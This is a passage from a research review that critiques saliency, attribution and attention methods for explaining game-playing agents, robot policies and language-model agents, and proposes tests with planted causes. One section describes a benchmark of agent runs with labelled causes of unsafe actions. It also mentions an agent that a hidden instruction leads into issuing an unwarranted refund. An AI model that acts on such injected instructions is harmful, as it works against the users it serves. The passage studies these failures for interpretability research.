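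Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents, all based on saliency maps. Every claim treated the bright areas of the map as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

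They then tested three explanations on their own agents, using versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state. If a researcher moves an object and the game redraws the screen, the result is a normal frame, whereas blurring part of a frame can create an image the game would never draw.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight tunnels through the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for them. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

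The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. Enemies near the agent seemed brighter on the maps, but only one of the five showed a statistically clear correlation between closeness and brightness, and that correlation disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own figure. Altering the score reduced the agent's reward, so the map was correct in highlighting it as an input that mattered. But the brightness hardly changed between alterations, even though some reduced the reward more than others.

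These three cases come from two games, and Atrey and colleagues framed most of the hypotheses themselves after watching their agents play. The Breakout test also checks whether the saliency follows the tunnel, not whether the agent aims at it. Its result weakens the saliency map as evidence but doesn't show what the agent had learned.

### Predicting the action from the credits

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether attributions could predict an agent's next move, to avoid relying on human interpretation. In Pac-Man, each piece of food counts as a vote for the move to which it contributes most, with more weight given to food near the player. The score is the share of frames in which the move with the highest weighted vote matches the agent's actual move.

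In a version of the game where the input lists the location of every item, removing one item at a time scored 68% over 7,419 frames. Three gradient methods scored 27% to 29%, hardly better than guessing among four moves. A likely reason is that removing a piece of food produces another position the game could reach, whereas a gradient measures the effect of the food fading slightly, which never happens in the game.

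On games with image inputs, no method scored above 46%, and the ranking of the methods changed. In Space Invaders, plain gradients did best with one voting rule, while SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, did best with another. The score therefore depends partly on the voting rule. A simple heuristic such as "move towards the nearest food" might also predict many moves without any attribution.

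Continuous actions make this test too easy for methods whose credits add up to the action. For example, marginal masking divided the cart's action of 0.5 into credits of 0.5 and 0, and conditional masking divided it into 0.3 and 0.2. Both pairs reconstruct the action exactly, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

### Following saliency through training

Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used relevance propagation to track each object's share of the total relevance throughout training. In Breakout, the bricks ended with about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO.

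Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose almost all their points, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and score display, which covered a similar number of pixels, harmed none of the agents. The saliency shares therefore matched a real difference in how well the agents coped with the new brick colour, which is much better evidence than the maps alone.

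The evidence is weaker for continuous actions. Selder and colleagues trained policies to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles, using images and readings from the body. Each policy outputs 26 numbers that raise or lower the muscles' activation. The researchers used zero, meaning no change, as the reference. One task was to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen, and the other was to park a toy car using a joystick. The body readings received more relevance than the images in the button task, and less in the parking task.

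Selder and colleagues suspected that the fixed positions of the buttons let the policy rely on learned postures. They trained ten agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres at random, and the buttons had more relevance for these agents than for ten agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009). But the agents trained with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those trained with fixed ones, so the comparison is partly between agents that had barely learned the task and agents that could do it. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they miss.

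They also repeated some of the analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. In two Atari games, the trends over training were broadly the same, but the amounts differed. In A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more relevance than the other methods did, although changing the bricks' colour had not harmed these agents. For the muscle-controlled arm, they repeated only the button comparison, and only with plain gradients. The difference was in the same direction but not statistically clear.

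Even full agreement between gradients and relevance propagation would be limited evidence, for the same reason as agreement among the three methods that Kim and Choi compared.

Selder and colleagues preferred relevance propagation partly because it assigned most of its relevance to objects in a version of Pong, while the other three methods assigned over 60% to the background. This is a good reason only if the agent uses those objects, and the attribution maps are supposed to show whether it does.

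### Attention and behaviour in robot policies

A similar question arises for attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different parts of its input. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the attention from the actions to the camera image fell on the robot and the objects it had to handle. On ten long tasks, this was 59% for OpenVLA, the model from which OpenVLA-OFT was developed, and 63% for π0.5. The attention also followed the order of the steps. When the task was to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, the attention shifted from the stove to the pot.

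Such percentages mean little without the size of the region. If the robot and objects filled 60% of the image, attention spread evenly over it would produce almost the same result.

The two policies also behaved very differently when part of the image was missing, a difference that their similar attention percentages did not indicate. On the same ten tasks, painting the whole robot black reduced π0.5's success rate from 75% to 30%, and OpenVLA's from 54% to less than 1%.

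A weakness of masking is that the results depend on what fills the hidden region. The table shows how many percentage points π0.5's success rate fell, averaged over four LIBERO suites.

| Hidden region | Filled with background colour | Filled with black | Blurred into a mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to handle | 76 | 46 | 29 |
| Gripper | 53 | 7 | 12 |
| Whole robot | 56 | 14 | 19 |
| Background | – | 25 | 8 |

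Filling the gripper with black leaves its outline, so the policy can still locate it, whereas filling it with the background colour removes the outline. The object ranks first in every column, but the order of the other regions depends on the fill. The background ranks above the robot and gripper when the fill is black, and below both when it is a mosaic.

An attribution method has an advantage on a deletion test that alters regions the same way the method does. For example, a method that ranks regions by blacking them out will do better on a test that uses black than a method that turns them into mosaics. IMPACT-VLA had this kind of advantage in Kim and Park's deletion and insertion tests. A fairer comparison would use a change that none of the competing methods uses, such as moving the object.

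Shi and colleagues also blocked attention inside the networks. When they stopped π0.5's actions from attending directly to the text, the policy still succeeded in at least 96% of trials on three suites. But success on the Goal suite fell from 96% to 11.5% when they instead blocked the earlier exchange between text and images. Much of the instruction's influence apparently reaches the actions through the network's representation of the image, so a map of the attention from actions to words would not show it.

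Interventions inside a network can cause the same trouble as unrealistic masks, as their results for the long tasks illustrate. Blocking the earlier exchange reduced success from 93.5% to zero, but success rose to 71.5% when the actions were also stopped from reading the text. The second block removes more information, so a lack of information cannot explain the complete failure under the first. The first block probably produced text representations unlike any in training, and these disrupted the actions until the second block stopped the actions from reading them.

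### Labelled runs of language-model agents

For agents that act through text, attributions can be compared with the labels in a benchmark. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen and colleagues divide each run into components, such as a user's message, a stored memory, or a tool call with its result. In each run, one component is labelled as the root cause of a particular later behaviour. The behaviour is an unsafe action in 532 runs, a refusal in 410, and doing what the user asked in 409. Some unsafe runs also have labels for the steps that spread an attacker's influence or carried out the action.

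A language model produced the labels, and a program and a language-model reviewer checked them. Chen and colleagues say that people also reviewed the labels, but they do not report how often those people agreed with each other. They acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations.

The two methods tested both use the probability that a language model assigns to the recorded behaviour. The incremental method adds the components in order and measures how much each one raises this probability. The leave-one-out method removes one component at a time and measures how much the probability falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

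| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asked | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 15% | 70% |
| All | 37% | 54% |

Which method is better depends on the behaviour, and a trivial rule would match the incremental method, the weaker of the two overall. The labelled cause comes directly before the behaviour in 511 of the 1,349 scored runs, so always naming the previous component would be right 38% of the time. Leave-one-out leads overall only because of these runs, where it scores 92% and the incremental method scores 45%. When the cause is further back, leave-one-out scores 30% and the incremental method scores 32%.

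A method can measure its own quantity well and still score low, because a component can greatly affect the probability of the final behaviour without being what an annotator would call its root cause. In Shah's example of the customer-service agent, an annotator might blame the hidden instruction, the decision to refund or the step that issued the money. Neither method lets the agent continue after a change, so neither measures how its later decisions would have differed. Removing the labelled component and re-running the agent would test both the method and the label.

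### A test that could separate the four views

A researcher who plants a cause knows the right answer without relying on annotators. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels that revealed the expert's move, and Mahale used a four-step chain. These causes were simple, so a method that finds a bright patch at the top of a screen may still fail on a policy that combines several sensors.

A more demanding test could start with a hand-written policy and vary its inputs independently. Before anyone ran the interventions, each method would have to register its predictions for several output functionals. For the cart, the four views could register these:

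| View | Intervention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Action of the moment | Raise one goal reading by one unit | The action at that step rises by 0.5 |
| Variation over a range | Use the same goal in every run | The variance of the final position falls by 98% |
| Fair division | With the start at 0 and the goal at 1, restore the two readings in random order | The goal adds 0.5 to the first action on average, and the position adds nothing |
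| Outcome of the re-run task | Replace the first goal reading with zero | The final position changes by −g/8 |

All four predictions are correct, so testing each view on its own question cannot distinguish between them. Using one view's numbers to predict another's results is more informative. For example, the gradient of 0.5 would overstate the first goal reading's effect on the final position by a factor of four.

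The variance shares can also mislead. The starting position accounts for only 2% of the variance in the final position, but the cart still needs its position sensor. If the sensor always reads zero, a cart that starts at 0 with its goal at 1 will move by 1/2 three times and stop at 1.5, well past the goal. How much the starting position varies between runs does not determine how much the policy needs to know where the cart is.

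The same test could use a hand-written controller for a simulated arm. The controller might have two identical joint sensors, use the instruction only when there are two cups, and ignore one reading. Researchers would register predictions for the next action, the cup's final position, the peak force and whether the task succeeds. They would run each intervention twice, once with the later actions replayed and once with the controller free to respond. The interventions would include changes that none of the attribution methods uses, such as moving a cup.

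Researchers could then train a network to copy the controller and repeat the test. The network might produce the same actions while using its inputs differently, so they would first have to check that it responded to the interventions in the same way as the controller. If it did, and a method succeeded on the controller but failed on the network, the network's internal computations would probably be the cause, since the task and the closed loop would be the same in both cases.
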